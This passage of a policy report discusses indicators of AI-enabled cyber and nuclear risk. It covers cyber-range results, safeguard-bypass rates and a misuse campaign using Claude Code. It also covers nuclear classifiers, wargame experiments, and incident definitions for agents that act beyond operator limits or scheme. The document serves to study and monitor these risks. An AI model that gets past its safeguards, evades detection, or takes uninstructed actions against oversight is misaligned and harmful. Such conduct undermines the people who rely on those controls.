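| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

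Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. On completions alone, the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are much firmer evidence, because the true rate is very unlikely to be below about 74%.

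The Decoder reported that by summer 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, so the range could measure little further progress. Zero Energy, the harder range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in December, separated the models again, but only briefly. AISI spent five months building it, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An agency that relies on such tests has to fund the next range before the current one becomes too easy. It should also run older models on each new range, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, because otherwise the effect of a new test could be mistaken for a change in the models.

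An error in the Zero Energy set-up helped the models. They began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though still without credentials, according to AISI's explanation, which Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore good evidence of what a model can do once inside a network, but weak evidence of whether it can get in. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

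Cost is a useful indicator because it affects how many attackers can afford to try. The Decoder reports that one full-length attempt on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Cost per success is a better measure than cost per attempt, since a low price means little if the model never succeeds. It is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so a $10 attempt that works one time in 20 costs $200 per success.

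Neither Zero Energy nor The Last Ones has anyone watching for intruders, so neither range tests whether a model can avoid being caught. Other tests suggest that models are weak at evasion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, the model scored 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that the models it tested left warning signals when defences were active and varied greatly from one run to the next.

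Models' poor ability to evade detection is less reassuring for an organization with no security team. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. An agency could test this by having authorized testers run a model against a random sample of consenting organizations, and recording how often the model got in and how often anyone noticed.

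### Developers' thresholds

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. In August, it announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) designated the model "Critical" on 1 September, the company's first designation at that level. A model can qualify as "Critical" by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

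The evidence included Astra's perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two unknown flaws during it. Under the direction of human experts, Astra then found new flaws in both a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

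Irregular was more cautious. It thought Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, because a well-protected company has many layers of defence beyond any single product, such as a well-protected browser. But the designation depends on how OpenAI defines "hardened" and how many systems it counts as "many". An agency should ask for the list of targets, the number of attempts on each and the amount of human help. The NSA's classified benchmark may eventually provide a second assessment, though few outsiders will see it.

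OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. The real figure could be much lower, because an attacker's requests may be too similar to be independent and OpenAI can restrict suspicious accounts. A better indicator would be the time and number of accounts that a skilled tester needs to get a harmful answer.

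### Attacks in the real world

Reports from AI companies are the most direct evidence that attackers use AI, because the companies can read the attackers' requests. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* reports that the attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against 30 organizations and breached a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that 80% to 90% of the work was done without direct human control. Michal Wozniak, an independent security analyst, called the episode exaggerated and described it as advanced automation.

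Both can be right, because automating most of an attack can save staff time without making success more likely. A handful of successes in 30 attempts is hard to judge without knowing how many a human team would have had. The report establishes that one group used a commercial model against real targets, but it cannot show how common this was.

British evidence from a year later suggests a wider change. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers connected AI models to ordinary hacking tools and left them to plan, check the results and try again. Some attacks compromised systems or put services out of action. The NCSC found that the attacks exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. But the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more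 persistent. The number of attempts and the cost of each are therefore better indicators of this change than the novelty of the methods.

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November is harder to use as an indicator. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the government has not named the tools or finished its investigation. The department took services offline as a precaution, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026), so the length of the outage is a poor measure of the attackers' skill. Benefit payments continued.

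Agencies could improve such evidence by recording whether AI use was confirmed, suspected or not detected in every serious incident, and by publishing their criteria. They would still miss attackers who used AI only to prepare. The NCSC forecasts that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. Published criteria would also help to establish whether this happens, since people could otherwise disagree about what counts as AI-powered.

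### Exploitation times, flaws and losses

Other cyber data cover more events but reveal less about AI.

| Indicator | Link to AI | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns reported by AI companies | Direct, from the company's logs | Each company sees only its own users |
| Official counts of AI-assisted attacks | Partial, often inferred from the attackers' behaviour | Investigators now look harder for AI |
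| Time from disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation | None without further investigation | The fall began before models could hack well |
| Flaws found and fixed | Clear only if the finder names the tool | Rules for counting flaws change |
| Losses and insurance claims | None without further investigation | Fraud, ransom decisions and policy terms |

The time attackers take to exploit a flaw is the easiest figure to misread. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time from the release of a fix to exploitation fell from 63 days for flaws attacked in 2018 and 2019 to five days for those attacked in 2023. AI can hardly explain that fall, since AISI found that in spring 2024 the best models could still barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. A further fall since then might involve AI, but it might also continue the older trend. The average can also hide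 changes in how often attackers exploit a flaw before any fix exists. A monitor should count those cases separately, since faster patching cannot prevent them.

Counts of software flaws can also rise without any increase in risk. The public catalogue of flaws gained about 29,000 entries in 2023 and about 40,000 in 2024. Part of the increase came from the developers of Linux, who started numbering flaws in their own software in February 2024 and gave a number to almost any fix that might affect security. AI will probably raise the count too, which could be good news if software makers are finding the flaws before attackers do. The new US clearinghouse for software flaws could help by recording whether AI found each flaw, who found it, and how long the fix took.

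Losses matter most to the public, but they are the hardest to connect to AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024, much of it from investment fraud. Over the same period, ransom payments traced by the research company Chainalysis fell from $1.25 billion to about $814 million. These figures could support opposite conclusions about whether cybercrime was getting worse. Victims' willingness to pay and police action against gangs affect the totals, whether or not attackers use AI.

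Insurers learn about attacks that victims keep from the public, and they know what each one cost. Their customers are not typical, however, because many insurers require basic security measures before they sell a policy. Changes in cover also affect the number of claims. Since 2023, for example, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. Claims would be more useful if insurers told an agency the cause and amount of each loss and notified it when policy terms changed.

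### Patching speed and access for defenders

The NCSC advises organizations to fix flaws within hours. Few manage it. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organizations had fully fixed only 54% of the flaws it tracked in internet-facing devices, and that doing so took a median of 32 days. Suppose, generously, that half of all affected organizations install a fix within 32 days and the rest follow at the same steady rate. Five days after the release, the share still exposed would be

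2^(−5/32) ≈ 0.90

If half of the systems still vulnerable installed a patch each day, only about 3% would be exposed after five days. Patching speed is one of the few indicators that a government can improve directly, however AI develops. An agency should record both the median time to protect critical systems and the time taken to protect 90% of them, because attackers can concentrate on the systems that are patched last.

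Organizations have reasons to delay patching. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and hospitals and factories may need to test a fix before they install it. Some old systems cannot be patched at all, and the NCSC wants their owners to replace them or disconnect them from the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh acknowledged none of this advice was new. If organizations have ignored it for years, repeating it is unlikely to speed up patching much, so an agency should measure whether they follow it.

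Developers can help defenders by giving them early access to a strong model. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. OpenAI also planned to open Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, then more widely through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive work. It warned that the safeguards might sometimes stop legitimate security work. An agency should ask which hospitals, power companies and software maintainers have access, and how often the model refuses their legitimate requests.

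This head start ends when attackers can download a comparable model. In AI Security Institute tests on cyber tasks, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the leading models. By December 2026 Haigh was citing a gap of four to six months, and he expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Four months is enough time to fix a known flaw in most networks, but not to replace an old control system in a water plant. The gap is an average across tests, and The Decoder put the gap on The Last Ones alone at about seven months.

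### Whether attackers or defenders gain

A model that can find a flaw can help a criminal exploit it or help the software's maker remove it. Optimists argue that defenders should gain more in the long run because they have the source code, can search it before release, and can protect everyone who installs a single fix. Pessimists answer that an attacker needs only one way in and can accept many failures, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and get it onto every machine. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and critical infrastructure, notes that AI reduces the expertise attackers need, but they still need access to the target, a way to check that an attack works, and sound judgement.

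The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs between kinds of system. A browser that updates itself within days can benefit from every flaw its maker finds. Industrial equipment that nobody has updated for ten years gets no benefit, and attackers may use the published fix to locate the flaw. A single national figure would hide this difference, so an agency should track the balance separately for cloud services, office networks and industrial systems.

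Three kinds of data would help most. The share of serious flaws that defenders find before anyone exploits them would show whether defenders are finding flaws faster than attackers. The proportion of attempted intrusions that succeed would show whether better defence is keeping up with more numerous attacks, though agencies would need data on failed attempts, which victims rarely report. Tests could also compare how well the same AI model attacks a network with and without an AI-assisted security team defending it. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would make this comparison possible.

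It would also help to know whether software is running out of flaws. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works roughly for software. If two teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws in a program and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If two teams each find 100 flaws in a program and 50 are the same, the program has about 200 flaws. Only about 50 remain undiscovered, so further searching by defenders could soon leave attackers with few to find. If only five are the same, the estimate is 2,000, and many flaws remain for both sides to find. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two similar AI models will tend to find the same easy ones, which makes the estimate too low, so the teams should use different tools.

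### Turning test scores into expected harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to connect the two ends of the data. Nine of the paper's 20 authors, including Murray, did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Their basic formula is

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

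The researchers chose nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and divided each attack into stages. They then used historical data and expert review to estimate each part of the formula for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Next they chose two public sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench, to measure a model's ability. Experts estimated how each part of the formula would change if a model could solve problems up to a given difficulty. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and combined them to produce a spread of possible losses.

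With the models of autumn 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to how they produced the estimates, so it does not mean that AI hinders spies. Only nine of the 43 human experts they approached agreed to take part, and they judged only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. Its ranges were often narrower than those in the original estimates, which removed some of the very large losses and lowered the average.

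When both groups judged the same scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. Moderate disagreements can produce such a gap because the estimates are multiplied together. If one expert's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half of another's, the first expert's total is one eighth of the second's.

The weakest assumption is that a score on hacking problems can indicate how many people will attempt an attack, how often it will succeed and how much it will cost. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link the scores to these quantities. The link is most doubtful for phishing, the scenario where they find the largest increase, because neither set of hacking problems tests the ability to deceive people.

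The model also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI, and it does not account for improvements in defence. An agency could allow for safeguards by multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past them, but it would need a separate model of how defenders respond. Murray and colleagues advise against using their numbers for decisions. Their list of inputs is more useful for now, because two experts who disagree about the total can use it to find out whether they disagree about the number of criminals or the chance of success.

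A controlled trial could replace some of the guesses. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy result cannot be used to estimate uplift. Researchers could randomly assign security students to attack a practice network with or without a model, with AI-assisted defenders on duty in both groups. They would need about 80 students in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%. The trial could take days rather than the eight weeks of the biology trial, so a government could repeat it for each major model.

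## Indicators for nuclear risk

AI could raise nuclear risk by helping someone make a weapon, by helping attackers get into a nuclear facility or command system, or by giving leaders faulty warnings or advice in a crisis. Each route needs its own indicators, because a fall in uranium smuggling, for example, would not mean that the software that interprets missile warnings is reliable.

| Route | Leading indicators | Lagging indicators |
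|---|---|---|
| Making a weapon | Model tests, flagged conversations with chatbots | Trafficking reports, findings of nuclear inspectors |
| Attacks on facilities and command systems | Mock attacks, cyber tests | Intrusions, thefts, sabotage |
| Warnings and advice in a crisis | Official statements, procurement, exercises, doctrine, simulations | False alarms and near misses |

### Material as the main barrier to a weapon

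A group without a state behind it might be able to build a crude nuclear device from information that is already public, according to Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*. Its main difficulty would be getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, most of which sits in fortified buildings under armed guard. Its chance of success is roughly

m × d

where m is the chance of obtaining enough material and d is the chance of building a working device with it. Suppose m is 0.1% and a model raises d from 20% to 60%. The overall chance rises from 0.02% to 0.06%. The model has tripled the risk, but no further knowledge of how to build the device could push it above 0.1%. Better guards who halved m would halve the risk, however good the model was.

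Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) concludes that testing the security of nuclear sites may make more sense than testing the abilities of AI models. The forum, whose members' models would be tested, paid for the workshops that both papers draw on, so the papers should not count as two independent opinions. But the argument about material is much older than either paper, and nuclear specialists widely accept it.

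Obtaining fissile material is less of a barrier for governments than for small groups. A state with uranium and an industrial base can make its own, and much of that work is engineering, where a capable model might save years. Because a single nuclear score would hide this difference, testers should report help with the device separately from help with producing the material, and specify whether they are considering a small group or a state.

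### Government tests and the Anthropic classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that maintains American warheads and tries to keep nuclear material from terrorists, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the company believed no leading model had run in a top secret environment before. The setting mattered because testers need classified knowledge to tell whether an answer about weapons is correct. In October 2024 President Biden ordered NNSA to try to develop, within 120 days, a way to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks.

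The public has learned very little from these tests. Anthropic's account of the work gives no scores for its models. In April 2026, NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, submitted 12 pages of testimony to a congressional subcommittee. *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (Williams, 2026) mentions technical assessments of AI applications in one sentence and gives no results.

In August 2025, Anthropic and NNSA announced a classifier they had built together. According to Anthropic, after a year of testing, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it and build the classifier from it.

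Anthropic could not show NNSA its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they used more than 300. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

These three figures reveal the make-up of the test set. If h is the share of harmful prompts, and the only errors were the 5.2% of them that the classifier missed, then

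1 − 0.052h = 0.962, so h ≈ 0.73

A set of 300 prompts would have contained about 220 harmful ones and 80 harmless ones. Finding no false flags among 80 harmless prompts is compatible with a true false-flag rate of almost 4%, by the 3/n rule of thumb. Even at a rate of 1%, false flags could far outnumber real cases, as in the earlier example of questions about pathogens.

The classifier produced false positives once Anthropic ran it on real traffic. News from the Middle East led many users to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier marked some of these conversations as dangerous. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. However, they were using deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful attacker would avoid.

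Confirmed cases per million conversations would be a useful indicator, but Anthropic's account does not include it. At first the classifier covered only a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). An agency would need to know the share in each period, because doubling it could double the number of confirmed cases without any change in users' behaviour. Anthropic offered the method to other developers, and the same figures from several developers would be harder to distort than figures from one.

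### The ATOMIC Act

The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would give NNSA's testing a basis in law. It would direct NNSA to set up an evaluation programme that uses the Energy Department's national laboratories. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 27 July 2026 as H.R. 9965.

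The ATOMIC Act would have the laboratories check whether a model reveals sensitive nuclear information, gets around its own safeguards, deceives people or behaves unpredictably when the stakes are high, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). Developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to provide secure access and technical information. The department would report to Congress within a year and annually thereafter, and the programme would last seven years. Compulsory access would be the bill's most important change, because existing American testing arrangements depend on developers' consent.

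According to Deseret News (2026), the bill also defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include help with acquiring or using a weapon, the release of secret design information, loss of control over weapons or facilities, interference by terrorists or foreign adversaries, and scheming by the AI itself. An AI that gives a president bad advice in a crisis, without scheming, would not obviously count.

A larger weakness is the exemption for smaller companies. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, argued that testing the largest developers effectively tests the others too, because many smaller companies train their models on answers from the largest developers' models. That may be partly true of abilities but not of safeguards, because a company can copy a model's knowledge and leave out its refusals. The bill could do little about a Chinese developer that published such a model for anyone to download.

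By 30 July the bill was in the House Science, Space and Technology Committee (ExchangeMonitor, *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee*, 2026). It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

NNSA could not easily extend its testing to biological and cyber risk. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* allows it to spend its AI money only on its nuclear security missions. Agencies outside the Energy Department can use its laboratories for AI research, but they have to pay the full cost. An office that wanted one laboratory to test a model in all three domains would therefore need its own budget for the biological and cyber parts.

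### Trafficking reports and inspectors' findings

The IAEA keeps a database of nuclear and other radioactive material that has gone missing or turned up where it should not be. Its 145 participating countries reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, about 68% were probably not, and in 24% the intent was unclear. Many incidents involve lost industrial or medical equipment containing material that could not fuel a bomb.

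The yearly total of reported cases can rise without a new wave of smuggling. It rose 61%, from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but Shorouk News' *55% من سرقات المواد النووية منذ عام 1993 حدثت أثناء النقل* (2026) reports that experts attributed the rise to countries filing old cases late to improve their records.

The incidents that matter most are too few to show a trend. IAEA (2025) linked three of the incidents reported in 2024 to probable trafficking or malicious use. If the true average stayed at three a year, six or more would still occur by chance in about one year out of 12. A doubling to six in one year would therefore be weak evidence that the average had risen, and weaker evidence that AI had caused the rise.

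Thefts are more informative about where security fails. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts or attempted thefts since 1993. The share that happened during authorized transport has risen to nearly 70% in the past decade. If AI helped thieves plan, shipments would be a sensible place to look for the effect. But the IAEA publishes only combined figures, so outsiders can't match thefts to countries or routes. Pashby (2026) had to get the British figure for *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015* from the Home Office.

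The IAEA's inspections look for weapon programmes run by states. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* reports that inspectors carried out almost 3,000 checks at more than 1,400 sites in 2025. In 75 countries that had accepted wider inspections, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was still in peaceful use. In another 63 that had accepted them, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had any other. The agency has therefore not yet ruled out undeclared activity in those 63 countries, which would include a secret plant that a government used AI to design.

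Secret nuclear material can take many years to find. Inspectors had questions about Syria from 2007, when Israel bombed a suspected reactor there. Vindobona's *IAEA Expresses Concern* (2026) reports the discovery of undeclared nuclear material in the country. Syria's transitional government announced the discovery in August 2026, more than a year after the old regime fell.

### Attacks on facilities and command systems

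The experts whom Lackner and Kara consulted thought AI was most likely to help an attacker choose a target and plan. Civilian nuclear operators publish a great deal of information in licence applications, environmental studies and court cases. Few people could read it all, but a model can combine it and perhaps infer what an official has blacked out. Some experts doubted that the newest models add much, because older software could also sift large amounts of data. At the most dangerous sites, an attacker would probably still have to get into the building.

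Operators could measure this risk themselves. Once a year, a site's security staff could give a current AI model only public documents, count how many protected facts it works out correctly, and compare that with the number colleagues work out using a search engine. The details would have to stay secret, but a regulator could publish the average for all sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stages mock attacks on commercial nuclear power plants. If planners used AI for a randomly chosen half of these attacks, the commission could see whether AI-assisted plans succeed more often.

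The Frontier Model Forum found that digital attacks on nuclear plants require much the same abilities as attacks on other critical infrastructure, so the cyber tests apply here too. But many plants physically separate their most important control systems from the internet, so a model that is good at moving through an office network might never reach them.

In July 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into the network of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, though the Energy Department said they had affected very few systems. Such intrusions can be counted, but investigators rarely publish enough to show whether AI played a part. For military systems the best public evidence is often an audit. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapons they examined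 that were under development. A repeat audit that included AI-assisted testers would be a better guide to the security of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than any score on a public test, even if most of the audit stayed classified.

### AI in warning systems and crisis advice

Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, describes how AI in nuclear command could make a crisis more dangerous. It could cause false alarms, give hackers new openings and shorten the time leaders have to think. It could also make a state doubt that its forces would survive an attack. A government that believes an opponent's AI can find its hidden missiles may feel pressure to fire them before it loses them.

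False alarms are a problem even for a very accurate warning system, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and the system never misses one but raises a false alarm once in ten years. When it sounds, the chance that the attack is real is about

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.000274) ≈ 0.4%

If AI cut false alarms to one in a century, the share of alarms that are real would rise to about 3.5%. Nearly all alarms would still be false, but staff might trust the system more because it had so rarely been wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. The public learned of this only in the 1990s, so near misses are a very late indicator.

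Outsiders can watch four earlier signs.

| Indicator | Worrying change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official statements | A state narrows or drops a promise of human control | Practice may differ from the promise |
| Procurement | Orders for AI in missile warning with no demand for independent testing | Secret programmes, vague contracts |
| Exercises | Staff practise acting on an AI warning without a second source | Armed forces publish dates and units, not decisions |
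| Doctrine | A state plans to fire before incoming warheads land | Governments keep it ambiguous on purpose |

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best-known official statement on the subject, and it was the first time the two governments had said so together. They did not define human control or agree on any way to check it. Human control over the decision also does not prevent a president from ordering a launch because software has misread a radar signal.

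Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, all but Israel and North Korea. The number of commitments therefore has little room to rise, and changes in their wording will be more informative. For example, the Biden administration promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human involved in actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which also covers the warning and advice that come before the decision. A later document that mentioned only the decision would be a weaker promise.

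Analysts need to read procurement and doctrine together. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that the United States would spend $79 billion over ten years modernizing nuclear command, communications and early warning, but the estimate has no separate line for AI. Even a known AI purchase could be harmless if the software only schedules maintenance, or serious if it ranks incoming threats. Doctrine helps determine which errors matter. Russia's doctrine of November 2024 allows nuclear use if Russia receives reliable information that a massive air and missile attack has been launched and is crossing its border. A false warning is more dangerous under such a policy than under a policy of waiting for the first explosion.

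### Language models in simulated crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest public experiment on this subject, tested how language models advise governments. Specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. Changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or it could recommend threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

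The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of these responses, and nearly all of these recommendations were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The country being advised affected the recommendations more than the added pressure did. Averaged across models, the share recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use was 31% when the adviser served North Korea and 10% when it served the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

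The inconsistency of the answers may be the more useful finding. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another, so a leader who asked twice might get opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

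A smaller experiment produced far more alarming results. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only one side knew it was an accident. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear attack was rare, but no model gave way or withdrew.

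GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole gap between under 2% and 95%. The lower figure is a share of single answers, while the higher one is a share of whole games with many turns, in which either side could strike. Payne's players were rivals who could win or lose, while the models in the other study gave one recommendation and were not shown what followed. Time limits also changed behaviour greatly, as GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Neither nuclear-use figure is a fixed property of a model, and neither should be used to estimate the chance of war.

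These experiments cannot show how real command systems behave. They used general-purpose models, while an armed force might use one specially trained on secret data and given its own instructions. They also left out the officers who would question a recommendation and the procedures between advice and a launch order. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so it is unknown whether generals would have threatened nuclear force more or less often than the models did. The results do show why any armed force that wants a language model as an adviser should ask it the same question many times and measure how often the answer changes.

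### Thin evidence and what outsiders can still measure

Nuclear risk has the least public evidence of the three domains because secrecy affects every stage of the work. Developers can't design good tests without secret information about threats and weak points, and governments don't publish the results of the tests they run. States also hide what AI their forces use, which, as Garcia notes, encourages rivals to assume the worst. Some of this secrecy is necessary, but officials can take it too far. In July 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) reported that NNSA had blacked out the entire unclassified summary of a study on ageing plutonium. The full text came out a month later. The study had nothing to do with AI, but it suggests that even unclassified findings about models might reach the public only under pressure.

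Independent groups can still do useful work at low cost because Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and prompts. Anyone can run them on each new model and check whether it recommends nuclear threats more often than the last. A panel of retired officers and diplomats could answer the same questions to provide the missing human comparison. Researchers should also translate the prompts, because an earlier study found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

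A controlled trial would measure more directly how AI advice changes people's decisions. Researchers could randomly assign teams of experienced officials to play the same crisis with or without an AI adviser, and include a false missile warning in some of the games. About 200 teams in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share that threaten nuclear force, but that many experienced teams would be hard to find. Measuring how long each team takes to question the false warning would require fewer teams, because every team that receives the warning provides a result.

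## Getting incident reports from AI developers

Many indicators for biological, cyber and nuclear risk depend on records that only AI developers hold, such as blocked requests, closed accounts and logs of what agents did during a test. A government can ask for regular statistics on these, but it also needs prompt reports when something goes wrong. It has to decide in advance which events count, who must report them, who receives the reports, how soon they are due, and what protection a company gets when it admits a failure.

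The hardest part is deciding which events count as incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model, and that any event that weakens a claim in that case should count. For example, if a developer had claimed that its classifiers stop novices from getting help with pathogens, a new way to bypass them would count even if no one had yet used it to cause harm. This definition works in all three domains, but developers could reduce what they have to report by making fewer claims. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* uses cybersecurity to illustrate the trade-offs in defining an incident. If a company's definition is too narrow, it misses attacks; if it is too broad, it wastes the security team's time; and if it is complicated, the company loses time deciding whether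 it applies.

The developer may not hold all the evidence about an incident, which makes it harder to decide who should report it. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop noted that cloud companies, resellers and other vendors may control the technical records, according to ExecutiveGov. They wanted contracts to require notice of incidents and reports to follow a common format. Without a common format, an agency would struggle to tell whether two companies were describing the same failure.

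### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued joint guidance for organizations that train or test AI agents. The document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, sets out ten voluntary practices. It defines a *control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromise the limits their operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *near miss* is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

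A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates with an AI system. An agent that breaks into another company's network without permission causes both. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment or moves machinery it should have left alone may cause only a control incident, which an agency that collects only cyber reports could miss.

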